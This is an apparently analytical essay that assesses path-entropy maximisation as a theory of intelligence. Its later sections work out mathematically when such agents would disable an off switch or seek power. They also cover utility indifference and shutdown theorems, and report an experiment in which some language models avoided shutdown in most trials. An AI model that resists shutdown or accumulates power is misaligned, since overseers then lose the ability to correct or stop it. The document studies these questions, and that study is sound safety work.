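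Shah and colleagues' flock model shows that two versions of the rule of keeping options open can make opposite predictions. It doesn't compare the versions cleanly, because its agents' options are defined by their heading instead of their view, and a tendency to align is built into how they move. Shah and colleagues leave fitting such models to real flock data for future work. As of 2026, no published experiment with robots or animals appears to have tested future-state maximisation against a rival rule.

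### Searching for moves in Atari games

Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester based Fractal AI on causal entropic forces, but added a reward. *Solving Atari Games Using Fractals And Entropy* (Hernández Cerezo, Duran Ballester and Baxevanakis, 2018) describes its search method, Fractal Monte Carlo, and reports tests on 55 Atari games.

The program starts many copies of the game, called walkers, from the present state. Each walker makes a random move. The program then compares it with another walker chosen at random, rescales the game reward and the distance between the two walkers' observations so that neither is negative, and multiplies them to get a "virtual reward". Walkers that have a low virtual reward, or are in a state the programmer has marked as dead, are likely to jump to the position of a better walker. The program repeats these steps until it reaches its time horizon or runs out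 of computation. It then counts how many walkers descend from each possible first move and uses these counts to choose the real move.

The distance factor keeps the walkers from all crowding into one promising future. This factor most resembles the 2013 proposal, but the program never calculates causal path entropy. Since the two factors are multiplied, a varied future with little reward can score lower than a less varied one with more reward.

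Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues report that the program beat the average human, defined as someone with two hours of practice, in 51 of the 55 games. It beat the best earlier results in 49, and in 25 it either surpassed the human record or "solved" the game, meaning it reached a score limit or could play forever. In 11 games, it reached a limit built into the game's code, usually 999,999 points.

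These scores are not comparable with those of learning programs such as DQN, DeepMind's 2013 deep-learning system. Once trained, DQN picks a move from recent screen images and can't take it back. Fractal Monte Carlo can save the game, try hundreds of continuations in the game itself, and return to the saved point before it commits to a move. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester describe this as planning with a "near-perfect simulation" and no previous learning. Such planning is legitimate, but it is an easier problem than learning to play without such a simulator.

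In most games, the program also had the advantage of reading the console's memory instead of the screen. In a comparison of eight games, this raised scores by an average of 61%, although one game accounts for much of that figure and the median gain was 24%. Another advantage was that Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues chose the settings for each game "by experimentation and intuition". In the eight-game comparison, which used the same settings throughout, the program reading memory beat the earlier best score in six games but reached less than 2% of it in the other two, Atlantis and Bank Heist.

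UCT is a fairer comparison because it is an established planning method that also tries out moves in a simulator. In eight games, Fractal Monte Carlo matched UCT's published score in Pong and beat it in the other seven. In Breakout, Fractal Monte Carlo scored 864 points using 866 simulated steps per move, while UCT scored 406 using three million. These results suggest that Fractal Monte Carlo searches efficiently, although a controlled test would run both planners on the same version of each game with the same amount of computation.

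Even that test wouldn't show whether variety produced the high scores. Showing that would require running the program on the same games without the distance factor, and then without the reward. Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues report neither experiment in their Atari paper, so the scores could come more from the reward and the copying of successful walkers than from keeping futures open.

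## Is maximising path entropy a theory of intelligence?

Wissner-Gross has described maximising path entropy as a theory of intelligence, in increasingly bold terms. In their letter, Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested only that adaptive behaviour "might emerge more generally" when physical agents act to keep as many paths open as possible. When the letter appeared in April 2013, Wissner-Gross told Inside Science, "we basically view this as a grand unified theory of intelligence". Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* described the idea as a conjecture about intelligent behaviour in general. In a TEDx talk that November, *A new equation for intelligence* (2013), Wissner-Gross presented the formula F = T∇S_τ and, according to the transcript, *An equation for intelligence*, called it the closest equivalent to an "E=mc2 for intelligence" that he had seen.

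A few working simulations can support the claim that a causal entropic force produces some adaptive behaviour. In his talk, however, Wissner-Gross made the stronger claim that intelligence is such a force. To support that, he would have to show that intelligent people and animals maximise path entropy, and that whatever maximises it is intelligent.

There is a good argument for the bolder claim. Most goals are easier to reach for someone who is alive, free to move and well supplied with tools, money and friends. An agent that secured these advantages without any particular goal would look capable when judged against almost any goal, and it would be ready if its circumstances changed. Wissner-Gross and Freer call this a "uniform aptitude for adaptiveness to future change" and suggest that it could help an agent survive. If they are right, a physicist could predict what an organism will do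 from its abilities and surroundings, without knowing what it wants.

In his talk, Wissner-Gross illustrated this ambition with aliens who watch the Earth through telescopes for billions of years. Asteroids keep hitting the planet until about the year 2000, when they start to veer away or explode before impact. The aliens have no concept of intelligence, so they need a physical theory of why the impacts stop. Path entropy would give them one, since an impact would remove many futures. But the ordinary explanation, that people don't want to die, predicts the same thing. To choose between the explanations, the aliens would need a case in which people could keep more futures open by giving up something they wanted.

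### What Entropica demonstrated

Wissner-Gross and Freer used software called Entropica, and Wissner-Gross gave a start-up company the same name. A promotional video he showed during the talk contains seven demonstrations. Three of them, the balanced pole and the puzzles about tools and cooperation, match simulations in the 2013 letter. In the other four, Entropica plays the video game Pong against itself, keeps a social network connected while friends drift apart, steers a fleet of ships through the Panama Canal, and trades a stock.

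The video appears to be the only published evidence for these four. As of May 2026, the publication list on Wissner-Gross's website included no research paper after 2013 whose title refers to causal entropic forces or Entropica. Without a description of the methods, nobody can tell how often the software succeeded or what its programmers built into each problem.

The narrator of the Entropica video first says that the program could "earn money trading stocks", but later explains that it traded a "simulated range traded stock", meaning one whose price moves between limits. If such a stock swings between 90 and 110 dollars, anyone who buys at the bottom and sells at the top gains 22% on each swing and has more than seven times the original money after ten swings. The exponential growth in the video could therefore come from the simulated market. A more demanding test would use real prices that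 the programmers had not seen, and would compare Entropica with a program that maximised profit.

### Invented physics and the value of a short equation

In May 2013, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the work in the *New Yorker*. They objected, among other things, that its physics is made up, because real particles don't look ahead and steer towards varied futures. The science writer Philip Ball (2013) had already written, in his account of the letter, that there was no real reason why the particles should obey the force and that the researchers "just imposed that property", but he didn't think this counted against the letter.

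Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, defended maximising path entropy as an example of a healthy tradition in which physicists ask what would happen if a system followed a different rule. Cosmologists and string theorists do this often, and it helps them learn which features of a law produce which effects. Ball also thought this rule was well motivated, partly because physicists already calculate the behaviour of photons by adding up all their possible paths. That comparison is weak, since the sum over paths gives the probability that a photon arrives somewhere and doesn't push it towards places with more paths ahead.

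Ball's main defence works for the letter as exploratory physics, but it doesn't help the theory of intelligence, which has to describe the laws that people and animals follow in this world. A better reply is that no new physics is necessary. A brain made of ordinary matter could estimate how many futures each action leaves open and choose accordingly, as Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest. The theory then becomes a claim about how brains choose. That claim needs evidence from psychology and neuroscience, and calling the process a force adds little. Kappen's proof that the force is zero under constant noise is a separate problem, because it concerns whether the equation gives the claimed behaviour even in an imaginary world.

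After watching the Entropica video, Ball came to agree partly with the critics. He still found the letter interesting and "quite soberly presented", but thought the video "rather over the top". He argued that showing real animals next to the discs implied that the model explained the animals' behaviour. He doubted that Entropica had made money outside a simple simulation, and wondered how the tool puzzle could be useful in agriculture, which the narrator had named as an application.

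Ball also quoted Davis on why they disagreed. Davis suggested that physicists may admire a short equation that produces something resembling elementary intelligence. He and Marcus look for theories with explanatory or computational power, and "care very little about parsimony". In their view, neither useful psychological theories nor useful AI programs are especially parsimonious.

Davis's standard seems right for a theory of intelligence. A short equation is valuable if it replaces many separate assumptions, but F = T∇S_τ leaves most of them to whoever applies it. The programmer must choose the horizon, the coordinates that count and the layout of each puzzle. The 2013 demonstrations are also toy problems with only a few moving parts. Physicists often learn from toy problems, so using them isn't a fault in the letter, but success with four of them is weak evidence for a universal theory.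 Later programs have handled harder problems, such as a simulated four-legged robot and Atari games, but they used different objectives and, for Atari, a reward.

### The world model

An agent can't count its possible futures without knowing what effects its actions would have. In the 2013 simulations, the program could calculate those effects from the same mechanics that governed the discs. A real agent would first have to learn a model of its world, and much of what we ordinarily call intelligence may consist of building that model.

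Suppose a traveller comes to a fork in the road. The right-hand road leads to five villages. The left-hand road leads to two villages and a river with a boat that can reach ten more. A traveller who understands boats counts twelve villages on the left and goes that way. One who doesn't sees the river as a barrier, counts two, and goes right. Both are trying to keep as many options open as possible, so one chooses better than the other only because of what they know.

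A defender can reply that every theory of choice has this gap. Someone who maximises money also needs to know what the boat does, and nobody rejects rational choice theory because it doesn't explain how people learn about boats. This is a fair answer to anyone who says the principle is false, but it also means that the principle covers only part of intelligence, while Wissner-Gross offered it as an equation for the whole. Some definitions of intelligence centre on the missing part. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. The 2013 program had limited computing power, but it didn't lack knowledge of its world.

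Wissner-Gross's more recent view gives learning a much larger role. In his newsletter essay *How to Compress AI Timelines*, he writes that intelligence "is compression". He bases this on Ray Solomonoff, who showed in 1964 that the ideal way to predict a sequence is to look for the shortest program that could have produced it. Language models learn in a similar way, because a model that predicts text well can also compress it. He ends the essay by combining this idea with the proposal he made with Freer, using Solomonoff's method for the past and the causal entropic force for the future.

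This combination is more plausible than the 2013 equation alone, because it accounts for both the predictive model and the choice of action. But the essay gives no argument that a system that compresses its past well would also try to expand its future options. Such a system could use its predictions to pursue any goal, or none. A weather model, for example, predicts storms but doesn't act on its predictions. The essay also reports no new test of causal entropic forces.

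### When should an agent use up an option?

Keeping options open is useful partly because we can later take one of them, and taking one usually closes others. A person who accepts a job, for example, turns down other jobs. The objection is that the principle of maximising path entropy explains why we keep options open but not when we should use them.

Wissner-Gross answered a version of this in his talk by explaining how seeking a goal could follow from the principle. A traveller may enter a tunnel, where there is only one way to go, because many places lie beyond it. Similarly, an investor gives up cash now to have more later. On this view, a chess player tries to win because of what winning makes possible outside the game.

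A small calculation, which is not his, shows that this works if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose an agent has two choices at every step if it stays where it is. It can also enter a tunnel that takes three steps to cross and offers no choices on the way, but leads to a place with eight choices at every step. Over four steps, staying gives 4 × ln 2 = 2.773 nats of path entropy and entering the tunnel gives ln 8 = 2.079. Over five steps, staying gives 3.466 nats and the tunnel gives 4.159, so the agent enters the tunnel.

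The reply also applies to most eating. In the maximum occupancy experiments, agents ate because running out of energy would have left them with no further choices. It can also apply to many commitments, since a person who makes and keeps a promise may gain friends or business partners.

Maximising path entropy doesn't explain why an agent would use an option when doing so leaves it nothing further to choose. Suppose someone has a theatre ticket that never expires and is good for any one of four plays. At each step, the holder can wait or see a play, after which there are no more choices. Over ten steps, the holder has 41 possible paths, because they can see one of four plays at one of ten times or wait throughout. If every path counts equally, the path entropy is ln 41 = 3.714 nats while the holder still has the ticket and zero once they have used it. An agent that always moves to the state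 with the higher path entropy will therefore wait. At the next step it looks ten steps ahead again, gets the same numbers and waits again, so it never sees a play.

An agent that took every path equally often would do slightly better. At each step, it would have a 4/41 chance, or about 10%, of using the ticket. But it would choose the play at random, because all four plays leave it with the same future.

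Finishing a proof raises the same difficulty. Whether a mathematician's last line is valid or contains a mistake, about the same number of things are left to do right afterwards. A defender could say that the valid proof leads to new theorems, a better reputation and more freedom later. That may be true, but almost any choice can be defended this way if we may extend the horizon and add consequences until the total favours that choice. To test the theory, a researcher would have to fix the horizon, the model and the list of possible futures before seeing what the mathematician does.

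### The Go programs

Wissner-Gross and Freer support their proposal with the success of computer programs at Go, a board game that had long been too complex for computers to play well. They write that these programs started to beat people "by maximizing accessible future game states", and cite a 2012 article by Sylvain Gelly and colleagues. In his talk, Wissner-Gross said that the best Go programs try to maximise future options.

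This misdescribes how the programs chose their moves. The leading Go programs of that period used Monte Carlo tree search. From the current position, such a program plays many games against itself to the end, partly at random, and records who wins. It examines the moves that win most often in more detail, then plays one with a strong record. It would choose a move that wins 550 of 1,000 trial games and leaves the player 20 possible moves on the next turn over one that wins 450 and leaves 60.

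Monte Carlo tree search and causal entropic forcing both sample many futures, but they score them differently. In Go programs that use tree search, the programmers supplied the goal of winning. Once ahead, these programs often played safe, simple moves, because keeping the game complicated would have given the opponent more chances. The tunnel argument does not help either, because a Go program does nothing outside the game, so a victory cannot open new possibilities for it.

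The other examples in the talk have similar problems. Wissner-Gross mentioned robots that maximise their future freedom of action "in order to accomplish complex tasks", but someone had chosen those tasks too. He also said that the universe appears to favour states with a great diversity of possible futures, but Bousso and colleagues used entropy production only to estimate where observers are likely to exist.

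### Comparison with a goal-based definition

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter offer a well-known alternative in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They acknowledge that some researchers will disagree. Their longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), lists similar definitions by others, several of which also mention goals or tasks.

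Their formal version gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. As *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) puts it informally, the score adds up how well the agent does in all computable environments, with simpler ones counting more.

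Legg and Hutter define intelligence by the results an agent achieves, whatever method it uses. Maximising path entropy is a proposal about what drives an agent. Both could be right if agents that maximise path entropy also achieved a wide range of goals.

The two-door corridor from earlier shows why this is unlikely in general. Suppose an agent goes through the corridor ten times. In one version, it earns a point each time it picks the door with four exits, and in the other, each time it picks the door with one exit. An agent that only maximises path entropy always picks the door with four exits, so it earns ten points in the first version and none in the second. An agent that starts with the same door but switches if it earns nothing earns ten and nine points. The two versions are about equally simple, so Legg and Hutter's measure gives them similar weight and ranks the second agent well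 above the first.

A defender might object that the two versions aren't equivalent in natural environments. Food, safety and allies generally leave an animal with more possible futures, so path entropy could be a good guide in the environments where animals evolved. This is a reasonable argument for using it as a default when an agent has no better information about what to aim for. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't specify where an agent's goals should come from, so the proposal could fill that gap. But an agent should drop this default as soon as it learns of a better goal, so the proposal isn't a complete theory of intelligence.

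### What do people do?

Human experiments give some support to the idea that people like to have options. In the best-known example, Brändle and colleagues (2023) studied adults playing a video game in which they combined elements to make new ones. According to *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026), the players tried to maximise empowerment by making elements that increased the number of available reactions. The paper also cites work by Melnikoff and colleagues that linked high empowerment to "flow", a feeling of effortless mastery.

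These results are evidence about empowerment, not path entropy. In the element game, the player decides what to combine, so more possible reactions give the player more control. An experimenter could separate the two ideas by giving players a choice like the earlier one between a reliable switch and a machine that picks outcomes at random.

Lidayan and colleagues ran a broader study with 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12. The participants played Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and fend off monsters. They could play for up to 20 minutes and received no objective or score. The researchers then counted how many of the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe or mining coal, each player reached.

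Adults and children who reached more achievements also tended to have higher entropy and empowerment scores. The study's entropy score measures how evenly a player's time was spread over different states during the game. It covers states the player has already visited, whereas causal path entropy covers possible future paths. The empowerment score measures how much control each action gave the player over the next state.

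The correlations are also weaker evidence about motives than they appear. A state includes the contents of the player's inventory, so a player who makes a pickaxe automatically visits new states. Total empowerment is a sum over states, so it also tends to rise as a player gets to know more of them. A player who only wanted to make better tools could therefore score highly on both measures. Lidayan and colleagues caution that their sample was small and that the measures depend on how they defined a state.

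Lidayan and colleagues also trained artificial agents in the same game for a million steps each. Agents with an entropy-based reward explored less than the adults on every measure. They also ended up with lower entropy than the other trained agents, possibly because they pursued meaningless variation in the game's more detailed raw data. The researchers didn't train an agent to maximise empowerment because it would have taken too much computation.

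Among the ten children who talked to themselves during the game often enough to analyse, those who more often stated a goal, such as "I need meat!", reached many more achievements per life (a correlation of 0.80). Children may explore well by setting themselves one goal after another, instead of following a general drive to keep options open. Alternatively, children who were already more eager to explore may have talked more about their goals.

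## Would an agent that maximises path entropy avoid being shut down?

An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle would usually avoid being shut down, because it gains no more entropy once it enters an absorbing state. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use this to explain why their agents avoid death, and the same mathematics applies to shutdown if a modeller treats "off" as an absorbing state.

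Their proof also shows that the agent never prefers death, however restricted its life is. If α is positive, β isn't negative and the numbers of states and actions are finite, every state has a value of at least zero, and death has a value of exactly zero. A state with many options doesn't attract the agent if they all lead to death. In one of their examples, the agent almost never takes an action that leads to many further choices, because each of those choices ends in an absorbing state.

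The agents in these experiments starve, fall over or meet a predator, but none of them has an off switch. We therefore have to work out from the equations how such an agent would treat one.

### A switch that the agent controls

Suppose an agent has three actions at every step. Two keep it running and return it to the same situation, and the third turns it off permanently. With α = 1 and β = 0, the maximum occupancy equation becomes

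V = ln(2e^(γV) + 1)

The 1 is the weight of the off action, whose future value is zero. The agent chooses that action with probability 1/(2e^(γV) + 1). The figures in the table and the later ones about switches follow from the equations but don't come from any of the published papers.

| Discount factor γ | Value of running, in nats | Chance of choosing "off" per step | Average steps before it does |
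|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 33% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 17% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 6.94 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |

With γ = 0, the agent values only the entropy of its present choice, so turning itself off is as good as any other action. As it gives more weight to the future, it loses more by turning itself off. The probability that it does so never reaches zero, because even a rarely taken action adds a little entropy. For the same reason, it has no motive to remove a switch that only it can press. With γ = 0.9, running is worth 6.94 nats with this switch and 6.93 without it.

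### A switch that someone else controls

Now take away the off action, leaving two actions per step, and let a person turn the agent off with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The value of running is then

V = ln 2 + γ(1 − 0.1)V

With γ = 0.9, this gives 3.65 nats. Disabling the switch raises the value to 6.93 nats, so the agent prefers to disable it.

The more path entropy the agent expects to lose by leaving the switch working, the more likely it is to disable it. Suppose it has one chance to do so, just before the person can start using the switch. It disables the switch 95% of the time. If the person would press it only once in a thousand steps on average, this falls to 51%. With γ = 0.99 and the original 10% risk, the value is 6.36 nats with the switch working and 69.31 with it disabled, and the agent almost never leaves the switch alone.

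The agent would also temporarily give up its choices to disable the switch. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown at every step, it would accept three steps without any choices if the switch were disabled at the end of them. Those steps yield no entropy and the agent might be turned off before they end, but the plan is still worth 3.68 nats, slightly more than the 3.65 nats from carrying on as before.

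### What weakens or reverses the preference

These results depend on which entropy the agent maximises and how the modeller represents the off state. In the next table, γ is still 0.9 and the agent has two actions per step, except in the last row, where it chooses a number from a continuous range.

| What the agent maximises | Chance of a press per step | Value with switch working | Value with switch disabled |
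|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy only (β = 0) | 10% | 3.65 | 6.93 |
| Action and state-transition entropy (β = 1) | 10% | 5.36 | 6.93 |
| Action and state-transition entropy (β = 1) | 0.2% | 6.95 | 6.93 |
| Relative entropy against a uniform default | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy of a continuous action, range half a unit wide | 10% | −3.65 | −6.93 |

With β = 1, the agent also values its uncertainty about whether the person will press the switch. At a 10% risk per step, this adds 0.325 nats per step, too little to outweigh the risk of shutdown. Below about 0.5% per step, it is enough, and the agent prefers to keep the switch, but only by at most about 0.02 nats. The preference also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0.5, the agent would keep the switch even if the person pressed it three quarters of the time.

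An unpredictable ending can therefore have value even though the off state has none. This is why the agent in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* prefers NOISE to READ, although both actions lead straight to absorbing states.

Relative entropy against a uniform default removes the preference, because it makes the agent indifferent to states with only one action. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tried this objective in their four-room grid, the agent behaved like a random walker and soon died. With the three-action switch, an agent with this objective would turn itself off with probability one third at each step, whatever the value of γ.

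The indifference depends on what the default policy does after death. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that a default policy with the same full list of actions in every state, including absorbing ones, only subtracts a constant from the reward at each step. The agent then behaves exactly like a maximum occupancy agent and again avoids death. The researchers find this default hard to justify because it includes actions the agent can't take.

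Continuous actions can reverse the preference because their entropy can be negative. In the last row of the table, each further step of running lowers path entropy by 0.693 nats, so the agent would prefer to be shut down. But if a designer measured the same action in units a thousand times smaller, the range would be 500 units wide and each step would add 6.21 nats, so the agent would avoid shutdown. The choice of units matters because the calculation compares a probability density for the running agent with an ordinary probability for the stopped one. If the modeller instead represented shutdown as a range of movement that shrinks to a point, the entropy of shutdown would fall without limit, and the agent would avoid shutdown whatever the units.

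### Shutdown beyond the horizon

Wissner-Gross and Freer's causal path entropy covers paths only up to the horizon τ, so a shutdown after that doesn't affect it. Suppose an agent has two choices per step, looks ten steps ahead, and will be turned off after twelve. Its path entropy is 6.93 nats whether or not it cancels the shutdown. Three steps later, the shutdown is nine steps away and would reduce its path entropy by 0.693 nats, so the agent now has a reason to cancel it. A person could exploit this by making the switch impossible to disable at short notice. But an agent that ignores everything beyond its horizon will also miss distant food and slow dangers.

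A maximum occupancy agent has no such cut-off, but discounting has a similar effect. With γ = 0.9, a shutdown that is certain to happen in 50 steps lowers the agent's discounted path entropy by 0.036 nats. Given one chance now to cancel that shutdown, the agent would do so 51% of the time.

Kappen's proof assumes constant noise. It doesn't rule out a causal entropic force away from shutdown, because a machine that stops moving when it is turned off has less noise than one that is running.

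### Whose paths continue?

The off state has zero entropy only if the model leaves out everything that happens outside the agent after shutdown. In the 2013 letter, a path includes the movements of the whole system. People, weather and other machines keep moving after an agent stops, so the system's path entropy doesn't fall to zero.

This alone doesn't make the agent accept shutdown, because variety that continues either way adds the same amount to running and to shutting down. The choice depends on how the agent affects everyone else's variety. Suppose a robot has two possible moves per step and shares a building with a person who has four. Together they have ln 8 = 2.079 nats per step, while the person alone has ln 4 = 1.386, so the robot adds variety by running. Now suppose the robot blocks a corridor, so that the person has two moves while it runs and eight once it stops. Running then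 gives ln 4 = 1.386 nats and stopping gives ln 8 = 2.079, so an agent that counted the whole building's paths would prefer to stop.

Kiefer writes in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that, on the longest timescale, all agents maximise occupancy "in a rather selfless way", because the universe moves towards equilibrium and the boundaries between agents disappear. On that view, path entropy gives an agent no reason to preserve itself in particular. Whether it avoids shutdown depends on whether its designer chooses to count the agent's own choices separately.

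### Empowerment and the off switch

Empowerment is zero when an agent is off, because nothing it does can affect what happens later. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore avoids the off state whenever it can reach a state where it has some control.

An off switch that someone else may press lowers an agent's empowerment in proportion to the risk of being turned off. If the person turns the agent off with a probability of 0.1 per step, it has a 59% chance of still running after five steps. Its five-step empowerment is then 59% of what it would be without the switch, provided that its actions otherwise have deterministic results and the off state is the same whatever it did before. Unlike a maximum occupancy agent with β = 1, it isn't rewarded for the randomness of the press, so it has a reason to disable the switch however rarely the person uses it, and the usual greedy rule makes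 it act on even a tiny difference in empowerment.

An off switch that only the agent can press has the opposite effect. If an agent's two other actions lead to different states, adding an off action raises its one-step empowerment from ln 2 = 0.693 to ln 3 = 1.099 nats. The agent would keep the switch and, under the greedy rule, never use it.

### Would a value for the off state make the agent neutral?

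*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that people can safely turn off, that neither blocks nor forces use of the off switch, and that otherwise pursues its objectives effectively. Giving the off state a value can make a path-entropy agent indifferent to the switch, but indifference doesn't satisfy all of these requirements.

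In the example with another person's switch, the right value for the off state is easy to find. It is 6.93 nats, the same as the value of running with the switch disabled. The agent then loses nothing when the person presses the switch, so it gains nothing by disabling it. If the off state is worth 6 nats, the agent still prefers to disable the switch, and if it is worth 8, the agent wants the person to press it. The right value also changes with the situation, because an agent with three choices per step instead of two would need 10.99 nats.

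Giving the off state this value also causes trouble if the agent has its own off action. With the off state worth 6.93 nats and γ = 0.9, the three-action agent has a 13% chance of turning itself off at each step. It lasts about eight steps on average, compared with about 1,000 when the off state is worth nothing.

This payment is a form of utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 so that an AI system would neither seek nor avoid shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes two weaknesses. In a simple version, the payment equals what the system expects to receive once it reaches the point where someone can press the button. The system may still gain by avoiding that point, for example if it can reuse the button's parts. In the path-entropy example, if those parts gave the agent a third choice at every step, dismantling the switch would raise the agent's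 value from 6.93 to 10.99 nats.

The other version sets the payment equal to what the system would expect if it avoided shutdown. The system is then indifferent, so its objective often doesn't determine what it does. A maximum occupancy agent, however, gives equally good actions equal probability. If it could either disable the switch or leave it alone, it would disable it half the time.

*Human Control* (2023) proves a more favourable result, but under demanding conditions, including that the agent must treat every human instruction as possible and must still be able to obey at the second step, whatever it did at the first. Even then, utility indifference ensures only a weak form of obedience to shutdown instructions. It also gives the agent no reason to prepare for such an instruction, so the agent might build other agents that refuse to obey.

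Mylonas and Moreno-Bote found that their active-inference agent can seek death when starving carries no penalty. This setting looks neutral because, in principle, the agent then likes starvation exactly as much as any other state. But unless it picks the best action fairly consistently, it rates being nearly starved above being well fed, probably because it keeps being penalised for risk and uncertainty while alive but not once dead. The penalty of 100 they chose corresponds to a preference of 0.37 for death, on a scale where 1 means no aversion.

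### Shutdown theorems and neutral lifespans

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result about shutdown, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines. Under six assumptions about its preferences, an agent will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button if it prefers what it expects without the press to what it expects with it. A maximum occupancy agent with β = 0 nearly fits this description, but it chooses actions probabilistically, so it doesn't always take the better one.

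Thornley's conclusion need not apply to the agent with β = 1, because the agent can violate one of the assumptions, monotonicity, which holds that a higher chance of the better outcome is never worse. The agent values running at 6.93 nats and being off at zero, yet it prefers a 0.2% risk of being turned off to no risk. This tolerance disappears at higher risks, so it is of little use as a safety measure.

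Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what an agent may learn from a request to shut down. If people urgently ask an agent to stop, it has evidence that continuing could do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may then prefer to stop. This is a good objection for agents with such goals, but it doesn't apply to an agent that maximises only path entropy. For that agent, the request is evidence that someone is about to press the off switch, which is a reason to disable the switch sooner.

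Agents can also resist shutdown without maximising entropy. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow it cut the rate to 2% or less in o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Since the models had a task to finish, the experiment isn't evidence that they were trying to keep their options open.

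A different approach to neutrality uses entropy itself. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, train agents to be neutral about how long they run. They measure neutrality by

−Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l)

where L is the length of a run. This is highest when the agent makes every available length equally likely. For each length, they also compare the number of coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in that time. In small grid worlds, their agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

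Ordinary path entropy doesn't produce this neutrality, because a longer life has more possible paths. Suppose an agent with two choices per step can live for either two steps or five. There are four short paths and 32 long ones, so an agent that takes every path equally often chooses the longer life 89% of the time. Its neutrality score is 0.50 bits and its path entropy is 3.58 nats. A neutral agent, which chooses each length half the time, scores 1 bit but has a lower path entropy of 3.12 nats.

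Neutrality lowers path entropy by more when the longer run is longer. If that run lasts 50 steps, path entropy falls from 34.7 to 18.7 nats. Thorstad makes the same objection about coins, because a neutral agent chooses the shorter run half the time, however many more coins it could collect in the longer one. It also chooses the longer run half the time, so neutrality doesn't guarantee that it will leave a switch alone. Nobody appears to have trained a path-entropy agent to be neutral in this way.

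## Would such an agent seek power over resources and other agents?

An agent that maximises path entropy would seek resources that prolong its future or give it more options. Whether it would confine other agents or help them depends largely on whose paths its designer includes in the entropy.

Wissner-Gross and Freer's letter makes no prediction about power, but in a 2013 interview with io9 (available on Gizmodo), Wissner-Gross suggested that intelligence may emerge from the effort to control all possible futures. This would reverse the usual picture, in which engineers build a very intelligent machine and it then decides to take over the world. He also said that AIs may be "fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", meaning confined so that they can't act on the outside world.

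Wissner-Gross supported this with a story about an unpublished experiment. In an early version of the balancing task, Entropica controlled an agent on a pogo stick and "broke" the simulation by repeatedly pushing up and down. He compared this to an AI trying to escape from its box. A programming fault would also explain the behavior. Simulated bodies can gain energy from badly calculated collisions, and an agent that gets thrown around has more varied paths. If Entropica sampled its futures from the same faulty simulation, it could have found the fault without representing a box to escape from. Programs that exploit errors in their models are a real problem for engineers, but exploiting such an error is different from trying to escape.

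When io9 asked whether such a system would be friendly, Wissner-Gross said there was no universal answer yet. He pointed to automated trading systems, which compete for scarce resources and, at high speeds, respond little to the human economy. Those systems trade for profit, so they are evidence about competition between machines, not about path entropy. He also said conflict isn't inevitable, because cooperation should emerge wherever it opens more futures than competition. His example was the cooperation puzzle from the letter, in which the two discs' interests never conflict.

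### POWER and the 2021 theorems

The best-known mathematical work on power-seeking concerns agents with ordinary rewards. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. (This is Alexander Turner, not the Turner of the flocking models.) Their measure, POWER, averages over many possible reward functions R, each of which gives every state a fixed reward:

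POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*_R(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s if R is its reward function. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent can't change its current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An absorbing state has a POWER of 0.5, because the agent can't leave and the average reward is 0.5. If the agent can move between two states and stay in either, its POWER is 0.667, the average of the larger of two draws. If it can stay in the first state but must leave the second immediately, its POWER is 0.588 at γ = 0.9, because it can be in the second state only every other step.

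The main results are about "most" reward functions. Consider a fork where the left branch leads to one final state, A, and the right branch leads to a choice between B and C. The agent's reward depends only on its final state. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three states, and A gets the highest reward in two of them, so going right is optimal in the other four. If A is shutdown and there are 99 other final states, shutdown is optimal in only one case out of a hundred.

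Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that swapping the labels of some states makes everything the agent can do from one state match part of what it can do from a second state. The second state then has at least as many options, and for any distribution of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the second state as favour the first. Under further conditions, the action that leads to more options also tends to be optimal. A related theorem implies that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown for agents that maximise average reward over an endless future.

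The action that leads to more POWER isn't always the optimal one. In one example, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 0.75 and going north-east leads to one with 0.667, yet north-east is optimal with a probability of two thirds, because north is a detour for most of the reward functions. An agent whose goal was POWER itself would still go north.

A reward maximiser keeps its options open until it can reach the state with the highest reward, and then it stays there. An agent that maximises path entropy has no reason to settle on one option, because having options is its goal.

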